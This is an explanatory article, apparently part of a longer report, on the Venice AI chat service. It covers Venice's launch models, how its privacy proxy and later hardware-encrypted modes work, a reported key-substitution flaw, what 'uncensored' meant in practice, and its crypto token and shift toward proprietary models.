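So unrestricted models probably make some crimes easier, especially for people with little skill, but nobody has measured how much Venice contributes. Voorhees could accept this and argue that the benefits of private, free inquiry outweigh the harm, as people do for encryption, which criminals also use. That would be a respectable position, and he comes close to it when he admits that bad actors may do harm with what a model writes. But he told Chris that the existence of such technology is "categorically virtuous", which leaves no room for weighing the harm.

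## The first product and how it changed during 2024

Venice looked and worked much like ChatGPT when it opened on 10 May 2024, but the company had trained none of the models behind it. It generated text with two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. One was made by Nous Research, an AI developer, and the other was Dolphin 2.9, from a project that trains published models to refuse fewer requests. Venice generated images with Playground v2.5 and two Stable Diffusion models. Axios named Nous as the source of the text model while other outlets named Llama 3, and both were right because Nous had built its version from Llama 3.

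People could use Venice without an account, and a Pro subscription cost $49 a year. Çıtak (2024), in *Welcome to Venice AI!*, gave these limits in August:

| | No account | Free account | Pro account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Free | Free | $8 a month or $49 a year |
| Text prompts per day | 25 | 100 | Unlimited |
| Images per day | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |

Pro users could also upload documents and make high-resolution images without a watermark. Çıtak wrote that Venice had appeared "on Friday", but it had already been open for three months, so parts of the article may describe the service as it was in May. The monthly price had more than doubled, to $18, when GeekWire covered the company in early 2025.

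A free account required a password and an email address, which could be anonymous. It gave users more prompts and let them earn points, for example by sharing links that brought in new registered users.

### One prompt, from browser to GPU and back

The privacy design had two parts. Venice kept no archive of conversations, and it put a proxy between the user and the computer that ran the model. A prompt travelled like this:

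1. The user types a prompt into the browser, which sends it to Venice's proxy over HTTPS, the encryption that ordinary websites use.
2. The proxy can see the user's IP address and, if the user has signed in, the account. It passes the prompt to a GPU provider over a second encrypted connection and leaves those details out.
3. The provider's computer decrypts the prompt and runs the model on it. The provider can read this conversation, but the request appears to come from Venice.
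4. The answer returns through the proxy, which Venice says keeps no copy.
5. The browser saves the prompt and the answer on the user's own device.

Because chat history stayed in the browser, a conversation on someone's phone did not appear on their computer. ForkLog's *Venice AI Emerges as a Decentralized Rival to ChatGPT and Gemini* (2024) reports that Baker-Taylor described this as a consequence of the design. In July, Venice added encrypted links for moving a conversation to another device or sharing it with someone else.

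Voorhees told Decrypt that the GPU processes a Venice user's prompt in plain text, and nothing in 2024 stopped the GPU's owner from reading it. The Block was therefore wrong to report on launch day that Venice used end-to-end encryption, which lets only the two ends of an exchange read it. The phrase may have come from the encryption on each leg of the journey, but that isn't end-to-end encryption if a server in the middle can read what passes through.

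Venice's own proxy was such a server. In July, Voorhees wrote that "Venice does not see your messages or responses", which can only have meant that the company did not look at them or keep them. *Privacy*, a page of Venice's 2026 documentation, says that Venice relays encrypted text when a user chooses a special mode, which implies that the proxy can read the text it handles in ordinary use.

Users therefore had to trust Venice to discard the text and withhold their identity from the GPU provider, and trust the provider not to keep a copy. They could not check any of this from their browsers. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, calls the protection in Venice's ordinary private service "mostly contractual". Older Venice documentation described the GPU owners only as "a collection of decentralized providers", so a user in 2024 might not have known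 who those providers were.

Venice had the email addresses of people who registered with one, and it had to count prompts to enforce the daily limits, although Çıtak wrote that it had access only to a user's IP address. According to the 2026 documentation, Venice may process account or wallet identifiers, the time of each request, the model chosen and details of the user's device. Someone with both these records and a GPU provider's copy of the text could try to match them by time. A prompt can also identify its writer without these records if it contains their name or a draft of their CV.

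Still, the design was an improvement on a service that stores every conversation under the user's name. If Venice kept its promise not to store chats, neither a hacker nor a court could obtain years of them from the company.

### Hardware protection in 2026

On 18 March 2026 Venice introduced two modes that depend less on trust, according to AI Productivity. Both use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware seals off from the machine's owner and operating system. The chip signs a certificate identifying the code running inside, and users can check it. NEAR AI and Phala Network, two companies that specialise in TEEs, operate the machines.

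In the TEE mode, the model runs inside the sealed environment, but the prompt still passes through Venice's proxy in readable form. In the end-to-end encrypted mode, the user's device encrypts the prompt before sending it, and only the sealed environment can decrypt it. Web search and memory don't work in this mode because they need readable text outside the sealed environment. Both modes work only with certain models.

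The announcement of the NEAR AI partnership, reproduced in Raptor Group's *Venice is now verifiably private with NEAR AI*, acknowledged that the GPU in Venice's standard service, the older design, processes the conversation in plain text. It also warned that prompts on most AI services can pass through logging and monitoring systems even when the provider does not store them.

The new modes also have weaknesses. Bednar audited the encrypted mode in August 2026 and found that the certificates did not cover the model or the software serving it. The settings also allowed error logs that could expose fragments of failed requests. Bednar still thought this was much better evidence than a promise not to log.

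A more serious problem came out in November. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw reported by a security researcher called KTibow. The user's device sends a key that the sealed environment should use to encrypt the answer. That key is outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites the part that contains it. An insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed the flaw. Two and a half years later, Venice therefore still could not fully promise end-to-end encryption in its 2024 sense of "nobody in between can read it".

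### What "uncensored" meant in practice

Venice said that it added no restrictions to those already in its models. It also used its system prompt to tell the models to "speak freely and reduce concerns about offending people", Proudman told GeekWire in 2025. Çıtak had similarly reported in August 2024 that Venice encouraged its models to ignore the parts of their training that concerned censorship. Venice was therefore trying to change how the models behaved, so some early coverage was not quite right to call it neutral.

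Pro users could write their own system prompt. Venice's *What is God Mode?* explains that they could tell the model to talk like a poet, for example, or to avoid saying certain things. Users on the free tiers had to use Venice's prompt.

Free users also had to accept "Safe Venice", a mode that hid adult images and that only Pro users could switch off. It did not filter text, judging by *Expanding "Safe Venice" Mode to Include LLM Inputs/Outputs*, a user's proposal that it should. Baker-Taylor said that it was "not Venice's job to parent the children of the world", but Safe Venice did limit what free users could see. Voorhees's claim in July that Venice "never censors AI responses" was accurate for free users only if images did not count as responses.

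The models could also refuse requests because of how their developers had trained them, and an instruction to speak freely did not always override that training. One user complained on a privacy forum that Venice had objected to their language and declined to discuss physical differences between groups of people. The user concluded that the company was lying about censorship, and so perhaps about privacy too. Another user replied that Venice does not train the models. That is a fair defence of Venice's honesty, but the service was still more restricted than the word "uncensored" had led the first user to expect.

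In a later complaint on Venice's feedback board, *"Removing the system prompt" does not completely remove venice.ai's system prompt*, an anonymous user wrote that a hidden system message remained after users removed the visible one. It supposedly prohibited sexual content involving minors and told the model to deny requests that involved violence. If true, this complaint would be harder to answer because Venice would have added the restrictions itself, though the rule about minors would be easy to defend. The complaint is only an anecdote, and models sometimes invent instructions when asked what theirs are.

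Çıtak asked four chatbots to summarise the presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Google's Gemini refused, ChatGPT and Claude answered from out-of-date information, and Venice gave recent polling. On this single prompt, Venice was less censored than Gemini, but not less than ChatGPT or Claude. Its more recent information probably came from web search, which it had added a few weeks earlier.

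### How much of Venice was crypto

Voorhees told The Block that Venice was not a crypto app, and most people used it without crypto, by typing into a website. But anyone who held at least one MOR, the token of the Morpheus network, got a free Pro account. From 11 March 2025, users instead had to delegate at least 50 MOR to the company's address on the network, according to Venice's *How do I get PRO account access with MOR (Morpheus)?*.

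The MOR token may have mattered more than it seemed to, because customers could not pay in crypto at first. The Block listed permissionless payment among Venice's features in May, but three months later Çıtak described cryptocurrency payment for Pro as "coming soon". Until then, customers paid by card through Stripe, a payment company that would know who they were, although Venice said it did not pass on their identities. Customers could avoid this by holding MOR, but they had to sign in with a crypto wallet, whose transactions are usually public. They could not pay for monthly plans in crypto until the summer of 2026, according to Venice's *Changelog* (2026).

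Reports also differ on whether Venice ran on Morpheus. It can't have done so when it launched in May, though Unchained's introduction suggested it did. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Morpheus opened a public test network in July 2024 and its main network, meant for real computing work, in November. In May, Venice only planned to use Morpheus.

In January 2025 Cointelegraph named a different source of GPUs, Akash, a marketplace where owners of computers rent out spare capacity. This fits Venice's description of its providers as decentralised and does not rule out that it was also using Morpheus by then. The term "decentralised" applied only to the GPUs. Venice itself was a company that offered other developers' models and sent every prompt through its own proxy, although ForkLog called it a "decentralized generative AI model".

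### Web search, newer models and characters

On 18 July 2024, Voorhees announced that Venice could search the web. ForkLog reported that its knowledge had previously been about two years out of date. A model with web access became the default, and its answers linked to their sources. Voorhees thanked Nous for the model and Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, for the search.

Web search complicated Venice's privacy design a little because users now had to trust one more company, Brave. When Venice ran a search, Brave presumably received search terms drawn from the prompt, though not necessarily anything about who had written it.

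Venice also added new open models as developers released them. By December users could choose among several text models and more than 70 image styles, according to Plushcap's *December 2024 Summaries* (2024), which condenses posts from Venice's blog. People without an account could still send 25 messages a day, but their number of free images had apparently fallen to five, from the ten Çıtak had listed in August.

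On 16 December Venice introduced characters, a Pro feature. A user gave a character a picture, a personality and, optionally, files of background material, and the model played that role. Users could talk to a historical figure, for example, or develop a character for a novel. Venice compared the feature with Character.ai, a service built around such conversations, and stressed that its own users' chats stayed in the browser. That is a good selling point, since people may tell an invented companion things they would not type into a search engine. However, the GPU provider could still read those conversations, as it could all others on Venice.

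### VVV and the turn to proprietary models

Venice issued its own token, VVV, on 27 January 2025, creating 100 million of them on Base, a blockchain network. Jaupi reports in *Erik Voorhees’ Venice AI Launches VVV Token* that Venice gave 25% of the supply to more than 100,000 early users and another 25% to crypto wallets that held AI agents and certain other tokens. VVV traded at about $16 that day, giving the whole supply a paper value of $1.6 billion, which was more than investors valued the company at in July 2026.

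The token's stated purpose was to pay for Venice's API, which lets other programs send prompts to its models. GeekWire explained that someone who staked 1% of the tokens got 1% of the API's capacity. At the launch price, 1% of the supply would have cost $16 million, so most developers would have bought far less. The arrangement suits a program that sends prompts all day, but it ties the cost of access to the price of a volatile token.

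Voorhees could still say that the chat app was not a crypto app, because nobody needed VVV to use it, but this was much harder to say of the company. In hindsight, the points Venice had been handing out since 2024 look like a hint that it would issue a token, since crypto projects often give out points first.

The turn to proprietary models was a clearer reversal. Voorhees had said that Venice would never provide models from OpenAI or Anthropic. That made sense for a service selling privacy and open models, because only those companies and their partners can run their models, and the companies decide what the models refuse. In October 2025, Venice launched video generation with OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 among the options (Venice, 2025). That December, it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (Venice, 2025). It wrote in a heading that it now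 "hosts" all the leading models, although it passes requests for these models to outside providers.

Venice labels these models "Anonymous" and uses "Private" only for models whose providers have agreed to keep no data. The provider of an anonymous model does not learn who the user is but can read the prompt, and Venice does not promise that the provider will delete it. This is still more private than using an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, and users who dislike the terms can pick an open model. Voorhees also had a commercial reason to change course, because customers who wanted the most capable models would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

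The change weakened the promise of an "uncensored" service, a word Voorhees had applied to all of Venice in May 2024. By the summer of 2026, Venice's app displayed an error when a request broke a content policy and suggested another model when moderation blocked a request. Its API had also begun to mark which models were uncensored.
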